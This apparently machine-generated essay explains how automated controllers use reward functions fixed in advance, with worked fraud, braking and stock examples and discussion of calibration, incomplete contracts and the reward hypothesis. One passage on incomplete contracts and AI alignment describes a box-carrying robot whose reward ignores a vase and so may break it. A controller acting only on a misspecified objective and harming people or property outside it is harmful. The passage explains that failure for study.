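# When reward functions fixed in advance suffice for automated control, and how they fail in rare situations

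## What it means to fix a reward function in advance

An automated controller is a device or program that takes readings from its surroundings and acts on them without asking a person. Examples include thermostats, software that approves or refuses card payments, and emergency braking in cars. A controller can choose one action over another only if somebody has built into it, in some form, what the possible results are worth. The usual form is a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each combination of situation and action. Engineers often count harm instead of benefit and use a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Designers who fix a reward function in advance settle these numbers before the situation arises, so the controller then has only arithmetic to do.

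A controller with a fixed reward function can still act differently as conditions change. A thermostat with the same settings all year heats the house in January but not in July, because the temperature readings differ.

Controllers work in a loop: they sense, predict, choose, act, and then sense again. *Fully Automated Decision Making*, a chapter of *Prediction Machines* by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, opens with a Tesla driver's forum post describing one turn of this loop. In December 2016 he was driving at about sixty miles per hour behind a truck on a Florida freeway when his dashboard showed a car in front of the truck, hidden from his view. The emergency brakes came on although the truck had not slowed. A second later the truck veered onto the shoulder to avoid the hidden car, which had stopped because of debris. Nobody had time to consider whether a hard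 stop on a freeway was worth the risk of being hit from behind, so the software had to contain an answer already. One driver's post illustrates this order of events, but it is not evidence of how safe the system was in general.

The state is the set of facts about the world that determine what an action will lead to. Here, it is whether a stopped car stands beyond the truck. A prediction is an estimate, from available data, of which state holds or will hold, so a diagnosis counts as a prediction. A payoff is the value of one action in one state, such as braking hard when the road is in fact clear, and the reward function is the full list of payoffs. The policy is the rule by which the controller chooses an action for each state or, when it cannot observe the state directly, for each prediction.

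Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, write the choice in one line. Let x be an action from the set X of available ones, θ the state, u(x, θ) the payoff, and s the prediction, which turns the prior probabilities of the states, F(θ), into revised ones, F(θ | s). The decision maker solves:

max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

For each action, the decision maker multiplies the payoff in each state by the probability of that state given the prediction and adds up the results. The decision maker then chooses the action with the highest total. Textbook decision theory treats u as known from the start, but the three economists ask how anyone comes to know it.

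### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, draft of August 2017) calls the work of finding out u "judgment" and says it takes effort because someone has to think about each potential state. Judgment supplies the values, while prediction supplies the probabilities. This meaning is narrower than the ordinary one, which usually also includes being good at guessing what will happen.

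Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank that observes a card transaction. If the bank is sure the payment is legitimate, it approves it, and if it is sure the payment is fraudulent, it refuses. This takes very little judgment, because the bank only needs to know that approving is better than refusing when the payment is legitimate and worse when it is fraudulent. When the bank is unsure, it also needs to know how much it loses by refusing a good customer and by approving a thief, so the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order.

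Some invented numbers make this concrete:

| | Payment is legitimate | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +$2 | −$200 |
| Refuse | −$10 | $0 |

These four cells are the whole reward function. If the software predicts a 2 percent chance of fraud, approving the payment loses about $2 on average and refusing it loses nearly $10, so the bank approves it. At 10 percent, approving loses $18.20 and refusing loses $9, so the bank refuses. A second bank uses the same prediction software, but its managers believe that an insulted customer costs them $30, not $10. At 10 percent, refusing loses this bank $27 and approving still loses $18.20, so it approves a payment that the first bank would refuse, even though both have the same facts about it.

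Either bank can automate its decision by setting its four numbers in advance and letting the software run. In *What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) divided a task into data, prediction, judgment and action, and argued that automating it requires machines to handle all four. In a self-driving car, the data come from vision, the prediction is what a human driver would do given those inputs, the judgment is an assessment of consequences, and the action is steering, braking or accelerating. They expected computers to replace people wherever an algorithm can clearly define the whole decision, and gave autonomous driving as an example. Driving qualifies because, as Agrawal and colleagues saw it in the 2019 chapter, it is "relatively straightforward to describe (and hence, program)" what a vehicle should do in different situations. Someone already knows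 the right action for each state, so the software only has to predict the state.

In other decisions, a person has to work out the payoffs for each case after the machine makes its prediction. A radiology program may report the probability that a mass is malignant, but someone still has to judge how bad an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that this judgment can depend on things nobody has coded, such as the doctor's sense of the patient's personality and preferences. Waiting for the prediction also saves effort, because nobody has to work out payoffs for states that never arise.

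Driving is a less clear example than it first appeared. In the same 2019 paper, Agrawal and colleagues say that to automate both the prediction and the decision, designers must be able to specify the desired action for every possible prediction. They judged that a cleaning robot could meet this condition across a wide range of scenarios. It is easy to specify what a car should do in most situations, but they thought driving on public roads still required some human supervision because of edge cases for which nobody had trained the machine.

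In their more recent *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) keep this condition. They write that automation requires "judgment to be pre-specified", in algorithms, training data or decision rules, before the task begins. They name financial fraud detection as an early success because it needed little judgment and that judgment was stable. Their model assumes that the quality of pre-specified judgment equals the quality a human would achieve on the specific task, multiplied by a factor of at most 1. This assumption is disputable because it rules out the case where a committee with a month to think sets better payoffs than a tired employee with ten seconds. The model does capture the fact that the employee can see the particular case, unlike the committee.

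Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, called judgment uniquely human "at the moment" and said people exercise it where nobody can code the objective. By 2025, Agrawal and colleagues attributed some judgment to generative AI too. A reward function is still fixed in advance if its values were set before the prediction arrived, whether a person or an AI set them.

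### Decisions that follow one another

The bank's decision is over once it approves or refuses, but a car that brakes has to choose again a moment later, and its options then depend on what it did before. The standard model for such repeated decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(θ′ | θ, x) of moving to state θ′ after action x in state θ, and the reward or cost u(x, θ) of each step. The probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

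The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards over all the steps, so an action with a poor immediate payoff can still be the right one. If V(θ) stands for the best total the controller can expect from state θ onwards, then in a task that ends after some number of steps the controller chooses x to maximise

u(x, θ) + Σ P(θ′ | θ, x) V(θ′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V counts only the steps that remain. Designers fix u, the payoff of each single step. They do not have to say how good it is to be forty metres behind a truck at sixty miles per hour, because the computation derives that from the step payoffs and the probabilities. This saves a great deal of work. It also means that a small error in a step payoff can spread into the value of many states, and nobody ever looked at those values one by one.

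### Rules with no written costs

Many controllers contain no table of payoffs, but their rules still implicitly assign values to outcomes. For example, a bank may refuse every payment with a fraud score above some threshold, and the engineers who first worked on driverless cars wrote rules such as "if an object is in front of the car, then brake".

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. They assume that a right decision is always better than a wrong one. They then prove that the four entries of a table like the bank's can be reduced to a single number, how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, and that the best rule is a probability threshold determined by that number. We can therefore also work out the number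 from the threshold. A bank that refuses at a 20 percent chance of fraud and above acts as if approving one thief were four times as bad as turning away one honest customer. That ratio determines who gets refused even if an employee picked 20 only because it was a round number.

The backward reading gives only the ratio of the two costs, not their dollar amounts. It assumes that the fraud scores are real probabilities and that the rule is the best one for some set of costs, which may not be true of a clumsy rule. It also requires uncertain cases. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine him, so the decision doesn't show how anyone weighs liberty against public health. Deciding whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result would reveal a lot about that tradeoff.

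The braking instruction is cruder, but it also implies a trade-off. Read literally, it ranks a sudden stop above hitting any object, even a drifting plastic bag. According to Agrawal and colleagues, progress with such instructions was slow because there were too many possibilities to codify, and in the early 2000s several research groups turned to predicting what a human driver would do. Programs trained that way also have no written payoffs. The payoffs are implicit in the choices of the drivers in the training data, including their mistakes.

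### Wrong predictions, wrong payoffs and missing ones

The first bank may be right to refuse an honest customer. When the chance of fraud really is 10 percent, nine in ten of the people it refuses are honest, but refusing is still the better policy given the payoffs in the table. Three faults could also produce the same refusal, and the customer at the till can't tell them apart.

The prediction may be wrong. The software reported a 10 percent chance of fraud, but perhaps only 1 percent of payments like this one are fraudulent. In that case its predictions are not what statisticians call calibrated, which means that events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. With the correct figure, the same table would have approved the payment.

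The payoff may be wrong because the bank misestimated a cost it was right to consider. Suppose the 10 percent is accurate, but refused customers close their accounts more often than the bank assumed, so a refusal actually costs $30.

The bank may also have left a situation out of its table. Suppose a customer has fled a hurricane with their family and is trying to pay for a motel room at two in the morning, three hundred miles from home. The 10 percent may be accurate, and $10 may be a fair estimate of what an ordinary refusal costs, but nobody at the bank thought about what a refusal would do to a family in this position. The table has only two columns, so the software treats the payment as "legitimate" and sets the cost of refusing it at $10, without reporting a gap. This could also be called a wrong payoff, and the two problems are sometimes hard to tell apart, but they need different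 repairs. The bank can fix a wrong payoff by changing a number, while here it has to add a column, which it can only do after somebody has thought of the situation.

Contracts have the same weakness. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Jean Tirole's observation that parties to a contract can foresee a rise in the price of oil and still not think to index the contract price to it. The omission may even be sensible when a state is so rare that nobody ever acts on it, since Agrawal and colleagues see no real benefit in working out payoffs for such a state. But an unanticipated state does not have to be rare, since people flee storms every year.

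It is hard to tell the faults apart by observing behaviour alone, as researchers who study human decision makers have repeatedly found. Laidlaw and Russell note that poor choices under one set of preferences can look just like good choices under another. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers what simulated agents want from how they move around a simple grid, while allowing for false beliefs and temptation. A few observed actions often failed to single out one set of preferences, and people shown the same behaviour also gave several distinct explanations. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022), the economist Ashesh Rambachan looks at doctors, judges and managers. He attributes the difficulty to researchers knowing neither these people's preferences nor the information they had. He offers a statistical test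 for systematic prediction mistakes, which works only under stated assumptions about behaviour and data.

Engineers can inspect a machine's predictions and payoffs separately if its designers kept the two apart. The bank can check calibration by comparing its logged fraud scores with what later happened, at least for the payments it approved. It can also show the payoff table to people who deal with angry customers and ask whether $10 is right. Neither check is likely to turn up the motel, which the log records as one more legitimate payment. If the bank has trained a single program to copy its old staff's approvals and refusals, with no separate score or table, its engineers can't inspect predictions and payoffs separately, just as Rambachan can't with the judges.

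## Which payoffs are worth settling beforehand

The bank could keep adding columns to its table, such as one for families fleeing storms and another for customers paying a hospital abroad. But each column takes time to work out, and most would rarely affect a decision. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues model when this effort is worthwhile. In their model, programmers code the payoffs of common situations, people judge less common ones as they come up, and situations that nobody can tell apart all get the same cautious action.

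### One safe action and one risky one

The decision maker chooses between two actions. The safe one yields S in every state. The risky one yields R, which is more than S, in some states and r, which is less than S, in others. Before thinking about a particular state, the decision maker knows only that the risky action has a probability v of yielding R there. Judgment means finding out whether it yields R or r in that state.

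To take an example with invented numbers, suppose S = 4, R = 10, r = −20 and v = 0.6. Taking the risky action without judging the state is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average. That is less than the safe action's 4, so a decision maker who hasn't judged the state plays safe. Agrawal and colleagues assume this ordering throughout and call it the "Safe Default".

A decision maker who judges the state before acting does better. With probability v = 0.6, the risky action yields R = 10, and the decision maker takes it. Otherwise, the decision maker takes the safe action, which yields S = 4. The average payoff is vR + (1 − v)S = 7.6.

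Reaching 7.6 requires both prediction and judgment. Suppose there are two equally likely states and judging them doesn't reduce the payoff. Without a prediction, the decision maker should take the risky action only if it is good in both states, because its expected payoff is −5 if it is good in just one. This strategy yields 6.16 on average. With a perfect prediction but no judgment, the expected payoff stays at 4, because knowing the state doesn't reveal what the risky action would do in it.

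Judging also takes time. In each period of thought there is a probability λ of reaching the answer, and each further period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by δ, a number below 1. Summed over all possible delays, a payoff that has to wait for judgment shrinks by the factor

λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

If a person has an even chance of settling the question in each period, and each extra period reduces the value by a ninth, this factor is 0.9. Judging the state is then worth 0.9 × 7.6 = 6.84, still well above 4. Judging would stop being worthwhile if the factor fell below about 0.53.

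### Common, middling and rare states

Now let there be N states, where state i has probability μᵢ and the states run from the most common to the rarest. States 1 to k arise so often that people know the best action in each, and programmers code it. The machine can also recognise states k + 1 to m, but nobody has coded their payoffs, so a person judges them when they occur. The machine cannot tell the remaining states apart. It reports only that one of them holds, and all of them get the safe action. The value of the whole arrangement is

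V = Σ μᵢ(vR + (1 − v)S) + λ̂ Σ μᵢ(vR + (1 − v)S) + Σ μᵢS

where the first sum runs over states 1 to k, the second over k + 1 to m, and the third over m + 1 to N. Suppose the three groups make up 80, 15 and 5 percent of cases:

| States | Share of cases | What happens | Value per case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.80 | Machine follows coded payoffs | 7.6 | 6.08 |
| Middling | 0.15 | Person judges, with delay | 6.84 | 1.03 |
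| Indistinguishable | 0.05 | Machine plays safe | 4 | 0.20 |

The total is about 7.3, against 4 for a machine that always plays safe.

The formula leaves out the effort of working out the payoffs of the common states, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not been explicit about how judgment gets into code. Coding a state removes the delay, which is worth 7.6 − 6.84 = 0.76 each time the state arises. If settling the payoff properly takes effort equivalent to 1,000 in the same units, the gains make up for it after about 1,300 occurrences. A state that makes up 1 percent of cases reaches that number after some 130,000 decisions, while a one-in-a-million state needs 1.3 billion. A large card network handles that many payments, but no hospital will ever see that many patients. So whether a payoff is worth settling beforehand depends on both how common the state is and how many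 decisions the controller will make.

The boundaries between the groups also move. A better prediction machine recognises more states, which raises m and at first gives people more to judge. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that programmers could then study those judgments and code some of them, which raises k. The first step is less certain in their 2025 model, in which tools for thinking may or may not complement judgment, depending on the type.

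People also have limited attention. In their 2018 working paper, Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person who monitors more kinds of decision judges each one less well. Under that assumption, people should concentrate on the decisions where judgment matters most and leave some others to the machine, including those in some of the middling states, even though they would have made them better themselves.

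### When the default is not safe

The rarest 5 percent of cases contribute only 0.2 of the 7.3 total, but ignoring them can do serious harm. If the "safe" action actually has a payoff of −200 in those states, their contribution becomes −10 and the total falls to about −2.9, although nothing has changed in the other 95 percent of cases. A machine that always played safe would do even worse, at −6.2, so the fault lies in the default, not in the coding of the common states. If the risky action still had its usual odds in the rare states, taking it there would have kept the total at about 7.0, but nobody would know to do so because nobody examined those states.

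In a footnote, Agrawal and colleagues treat the constant S as a harmless simplification. They argue that only the relative payoffs of the two actions matter, so having to discover the safe action's payoff "would just add an extra cost". That is fair for a state that somebody examines, but in the last group nobody examines anything, so the extra cost never arises and nobody learns about the 200.

The formula can still hold if there is an occasional disaster, since it only requires the default's payoff to average about S across the last group. If that payoff were −200 in one of every fifty such cases and 4 in the others, the total would still be about 7.1. But somebody has to know the average before relying on the formula.

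In the chapter's radiology example, the safe action is an invasive examination, which reveals for certain whether a mass is cancer and allows the doctor to remove it. The risky action is to leave the patient alone, so the safe action isn't always the passive one. But the examination is dangerous for a patient whose blood doesn't clot, and refusing a card, the cautious choice for a bank, leaves the family at the motel without a room. The fallback actions of real machines, such as stopping or handing over to a person, can also be unsafe.

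Agrawal and colleagues' chapter concludes that the most complex tasks "may be more, not less, amenable to automation", whereas many economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, argue that people keep an advantage over machines in such tasks. In a complex environment the machine can't distinguish many of the states, so nobody can tailor the action to the state. If everyone knows which default action to use, a machine can apply it as well as a person can.

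In the worked example, the machine acts alone in 85 percent of cases, the common ones and the indistinguishable ones. Suppose a more complex environment moves one percentage point of cases from the middling group to the indistinguishable one. The machine then acts alone in 86 percent of cases, as the argument predicts. The value falls by only about 0.03 if the default is safe, but by about 2.1 if the default loses 200. The conclusion holds for how easy such cases are to automate, because "play safe" is one line of code either way, but whether it is wise to automate them depends entirely on the default.

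The argument also depends on people being no better than the machine at telling these cases apart. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) tests this in emergency room triage, using patients whom an algorithm can't distinguish. Physicians' judgments contained predictive information that was missing from the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score. They also improved on what any decision tree with at most three levels could predict. These models are simple, so a stronger one might capture some of what the physicians noticed. Still, using the default for every case the algorithm can't distinguish would discard that information.

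### Common cases with unknown payoffs

The model assumes that people know the right action in common states. Andrea Prat's (2019) *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, published alongside the chapter, gives a reason to doubt this. Prat agrees with Agrawal and colleagues that the usual assumption of known payoffs is "highly unrealistic". Even the bank, which handles fraud every day, may not know the long-term cost of labelling an honest payment as suspicious.

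Prat gives the example of university admissions. Software trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades fairly well, but what the university gains from admitting that applicant depends on whether its graduates go on to help its reputation and finances. Although admissions offices make thousands of these decisions, each new class adds data on grades but little on the long-term payoff. Prat expects answers about that payoff to come from retrospective studies guided by theory, or from qualitative work, rather than from better prediction.

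The university could still automate admissions by rewarding high predicted grades. Grades would then be a proxy, an objective written down in place of what the university wants. Prat describes the trade-off in terms of the mission an organisation gives its leaders. A mission such as admitting students who will get high grades is easy to check but may have little to do with the organisation's real aim. Improving its long-term academic reputation is closer to that aim, but makes the leaders' performance hard to judge.

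People also adjust their behavior in response to the rule. Thieves change how they present a payment once they learn what fraud software checks for, and Prat points out that a consulting industry advises university applicants on admissions criteria. Designers who set payoffs from past cases therefore have to predict how people will behave under the new rule before they have data on it. Prat's remedy is to model those responses, which itself takes substantial judgment.

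### Foreseeable but not foreseen

In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) explains why people drafting a contract can overlook something as foreseeable as a rise in the price of oil. Thinking through a contract takes lawyers' fees or managers' attention. The parties know their contract may have a flaw, but they don't know what it is.

In Tirole's model, a buyer and a seller can contract on a standard design. With probability ρ, the design turns out to be wrong for the buyer and loses value Δ unless the seller modifies it at a cost a, which is smaller than Δ. The buyer can spend effort looking for the flaw before signing. Finding it early saves the two parties together only the cost of the later modification, so the buyer should keep looking until the marginal cost of raising the probability of finding the flaw, if there is one, equals ρa. If there is a 1 percent chance of a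 flaw and a modification costs $5,000, even perfect foresight is worth only $50.

Contracting parties may spend more than this. The buyer fears that the seller will charge heavily for the modification, and some of the buyer's research only protects against that charge. Such research moves money between the parties without creating any, so contracts can be too complete as well as too incomplete.

A designer doesn't bargain with a simple controller such as a thermostat, so this reason for excessive research disappears. But the case for foresight is also stronger, because Tirole's parties can fix the design after discovering the problem, whereas a controller that has to act within a second can't wait for a modification. A flaw therefore costs the full Δ the first time. If Δ is $200,000, perfect foresight about that first failure is worth $2,000, forty times as much as in the contract.

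Trust between the parties also reduces the need for foresight. Tirole considers sellers who keep to the spirit of an agreement instead of exploiting its letter. If every seller behaves this way and modifications cost nothing, the buyer has no reason to look for flaws. Tirole cites interviews that the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay published in 1963, in which businesspeople described settling problems by telephone without reading contract clauses to each other.

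### Contracts that other people help to complete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare reward functions with contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state, as a reward function is supposed to do. Real contracts are incomplete. The contract "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" lists no exceptions, but neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

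Reward functions have gaps for many of the same reasons that contracts do. Contract drafters and reward designers both fail to think of some situations and decide that others aren't worth the effort. Drafters leave out conditions they can't describe clearly or prove to a court, while designers leave out rewards they don't know how to make a machine learn. Both may leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

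Writing down more payoffs doesn't always help, either. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, teachers paid by test scores neglect goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may similarly need to reward a self-driving car less for speed than they easily could, because cooperation with other drivers is much harder to reward.

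The comparison between reward functions and contracts breaks down when a situation arises that neither one covers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later somebody puts a vase in its path. Its reward function counts only boxes, so the robot ignores the vase and may knock it over. A person paid per box would walk around the vase even if their contract didn't mention vases.

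The worker avoids breaking the vase because law and custom add terms to the contract that nobody wrote. The employer might charge for the vase or fire the worker, other people might criticise, and the worker might feel ashamed. If it is unclear who should bear the loss, a court can decide. Both parties know this when they sign, so they can leave vases out of the contract. Law and custom don't add terms to a reward function, so the robot receives no penalty for an outcome the function leaves out.

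Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose to solve this with machines that can predict whether a community would condemn an action in its context, and that count that condemnation against it. They don't propose coding a rule against breaking vases, because the boxes may contain equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase may be sacred to those patients. They present this as a research programme and a conjecture, without a working system.

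Courts have some influence on automated controllers through the people who build and own them. An owner who has to pay for a broken vase has good reason to add a penalty for breaking vases to the reward function. But the owner adds it after the first vase breaks, while the hired worker avoids breaking that vase by thinking about how others would react.

*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) adds to the comparison that people often violate contracts as well as leaving gaps in them, so human contracts don't guarantee good behaviour. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies contract theory to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers draw the written rules for these models from legal experts, human rights declarations and public consultation, and sometimes from their own instincts. In constitutional AI, a model uses such principles to criticise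 and rewrite its answers. The principles are fixed in advance, like a table of payoffs, but a general one such as "avoid needless damage" can cover a vase that nobody listed. The model still has to work out what counts as needless in each case, which takes too long for an emergency brake.

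## When a prediction and a fixed cost give the right action

An emergency brake can make the mistake of stopping the car for nothing or of failing to stop it for a real obstacle. Once designers have decided how bad each mistake is, the right action depends only on the probability that the obstacle is real.

### The threshold for a yes-or-no decision

Let p be that probability. Let C_false be the cost of acting when there was no need, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there was. Each cost is the difference between the wrong action and the right one in the same state. Acting costs (1 − p)C_false on average and not acting costs pC_miss, so acting is cheaper when pC_miss > (1 − p)C_false. This rearranges to

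p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless stop costs 1 and a missed obstacle costs 999, the car should brake whenever the chance of an obstacle is above 0.001. If a miss costs 99, that threshold should be 0.01. Suppose a miss costs 99 but the designers wrote 999 by mistake, and the chance of an obstacle is 0.005. The car brakes, at an average cost of 0.995, when carrying on would have cost an average of 0.495.

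The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, as in Laidlaw and Russell's result. Designers who can't put a dollar value on an injury may still agree that a missed obstacle is about a thousand times as bad as a needless stop.

For the bank from the earlier sections, refusing an honest customer costs $10 and forgoes $2, so C_false is 12. C_miss is 200, so the bank should refuse payments with more than a 5.7 percent chance of fraud. The second bank, which puts the $10 cost at $30 instead, has a threshold of 13.8 percent. The two banks disagreed about a payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud because 10 percent is above the first bank's threshold and below the second's.

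The costs can also vary from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example in which refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and gains 2 percent of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15 percent, but a $2,000 payment if the chance is above 3 percent. The designers fix the formula in advance, and the software fills in the amount of each payment.

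Elkan warns designers to measure every entry in the table from the same starting point. Designers can easily count the profit on an approved payment twice, once as a gain from approving and again as part of the cost of refusing. If the first bank's $10 already included the lost $2, its threshold should have been 4.8 percent.

### Why the probabilities have to be right

The rule works only if p matches how often the event happens. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same threshold and warns that overconfident probabilities undermine it. Suppose the braking software estimates p as 0.0005 in situations where the true frequency of obstacles is 0.003. The car doesn't brake, at an average cost of about 3, when braking would have cost about 1.

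Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a formula for this loss. If a miscalibrated probability leads to the wrong side of the threshold, the average loss is

(C_false + C_miss) × |true frequency − threshold|

For the brake, that is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. The loss is zero if the miscalibration doesn't change the decision. For example, if the software reported a probability of 0.3 when the true frequency was 0.6, this car would lose nothing because it would make the same decision with either number.

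A controller with one fixed threshold therefore needs calibration only around that threshold, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also notes. But calibration across the whole range lets designers move the threshold when the costs change, without rebuilding the prediction software. It also lets them correct the predictions when the event becomes more or less common. Suppose fraud doubles from 1 to 2 percent of payments, while fraudulent payments look the same as before. The odds of fraud on each payment then roughly double, by a theorem of Elkan's, so a score of 4 percent should be corrected to 7.8 percent, and the first bank should refuse the payment.

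Even perfectly calibrated predictions can lead to avoidable mistakes, because calibration only means that predictions are right on average among cases with the same score. Suppose 10 percent of the payments that score 10 percent are fraudulent. Half of these payments might carry no risk and the other half a 20 percent risk. If the bank refuses them all, it refuses the half it could safely have approved. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this hidden variation the grouping loss, and they show that it matters most when the group's average is close to the threshold.

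They tested their formulas on six pre-trained models and 14 datasets for detecting hate speech. The usual measures of calibration error did little to predict how much recalibrating a model would improve its decisions. Their estimate, which takes the threshold into account, explained 88 percent of the variation in that improvement for one standard method. Further training could reduce the grouping loss, which recalibration couldn't remove, but it took much more computation.

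### When the average forecast is enough

Many controllers choose an amount, such as how much to heat or cool a room. Let x be how far above its target the temperature will be if the controller does nothing, and let u be the change the controller makes. Suppose that missing the target costs the square of the error and that the effort costs r times the square of u. The controller then minimises the expected value of (x + u)² + ru², which is

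E[x²] + 2uE[x] + (1 + r)u²

The slope of this expression with respect to u is 2E[x] + 2(1 + r)u. Setting the slope to zero gives

u = −E[x] / (1 + r)

If the predicted temperature averages 3 degrees above the target and r is 0.5, the controller should cool the room by 2 degrees. The spread of the forecast affects only E[x²], which the controller can't change, so the best action is the same whether the standard deviation is 5 degrees or 0.1. The expected cost is about 28 in the first case and 3 in the second, but no other choice of u would reduce either.

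Economists call this property certainty equivalence, because the controller can treat the average forecast as if it were certain. Herbert Simon proved a version for decisions over several periods in 1956, and Henri Theil extended it in 1957. The property depends on the squared costs, whose slope is linear in x, so the best action depends only on the average of x. It also depends on the controller knowing the effect of its action. If each unit of u instead changes the temperature by an uncertain amount that averages 1 and has variance s², independently of x, the best action becomes −E[x] / (1 + s² + r). With s² = 1, the controller should cool the room by only 1.2 degrees.

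### Estimating and acting separately

A real controller usually has to estimate the state from imperfect readings while it acts. In the simplest version of this problem, the state changes according to

x(t + 1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t)

and the controller sees y(t) = x(t) + v(t). Here w is a random disturbance and v is the error in the reading. Both are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve, and in this version both average zero and are independent from one step to the next. The controller minimises the expected sum of qx² + ru² over all the steps.

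Under the separation principle, engineers can design the best controller for this problem in two independent parts. One, the Kalman filter, computes the average value of the state given all the readings so far. The other multiplies this estimate by a number that engineers calculate beforehand from a, b and the costs q and r, without needing to know the noise. The filter depends on a and the sizes of the noise, so it stays the same if the costs change. One team can therefore settle the costs while another works on the sensors, and the combined controller is still optimal.

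Each assumption does a particular job:

- The squared costs and additive disturbances give certainty equivalence, so the controller can act on the average and ignore the spread.
- The linear equations let the controller subtract the effect of its own past actions exactly. Its actions then make no difference to how accurately it knows the state, so it gains nothing by trying something just to learn from the result.
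- The Gaussian noise lets the filter compute the average as a weighted combination of readings. With other noise the two parts can still separate in a linear system, but the filter is generally more complicated.

The principle also assumes that the engineers have the right values for a and b, and a controller that is optimal for one model can be fragile when the model is wrong.

### When the average forecast is not enough

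A shop loses 9 for each unit of demand it can't meet and 1 for each unit it can't sell. Demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The certainty-equivalent order of 100 is far too low.

Adding one unit to the order saves 9 if there is a buyer for it and wastes 1 if there isn't. By the same threshold formula as for the brake, the unit is worth ordering whenever the chance of selling it exceeds 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The shop should therefore add units until the chance that demand exceeds the order falls to 10 percent. The resulting order size is the 90th percentile of demand, 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126. Shortages and surpluses cost about 35 on average with an order of 126, compared with about 80 with an order of 100.

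With a standard deviation of 5, the best order would be about 106, so the shop can't choose well from the mean alone. A controller that stops a car behind a truck also needs more than the most likely distance, because stopping a metre too late is much worse than stopping a metre too early.

### Whether one number per step can express the goal

All of these calculations assume that the goal can be expressed as a cost or reward at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in his reward hypothesis that anything people mean by a goal can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number received step by step.

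The hypothesis fails for some simple tasks if the reward can depend only on the present state and action. For example, a robot that keeps passing through the same two junctions might be allowed to keep left at both or right at both, but not to mix them. If both permitted policies earn the highest possible total reward, left and right must each be a best choice at each junction, so a robot that mixes them earns just as much. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no such reward function can express an example with this structure. They give a similar example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

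Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function for a known, finite environment or determines that none exists. Knowing the environment matters because a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately while no single reward function works in all of them.

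Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. Under their reading of it, the goal must satisfy five axioms about preferences between uncertain outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
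- Continuity: if one prospect ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference in value between them, but can't reverse it.

A safety limit can break the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible, with at most one expected traffic violation a day. Plan A gives 100 trips and no violations, while plan B gives 140 trips and two violations. B breaks the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose the firm tosses a coin each day to choose between one of these plans and plan C, which gives 50 trips and no violations. Mixing A with C gives an average of 75 trips and no violations. Mixing B with C gives an average of 95 trips and one violation, which is within the limit, so the firm prefers the mixture containing B.

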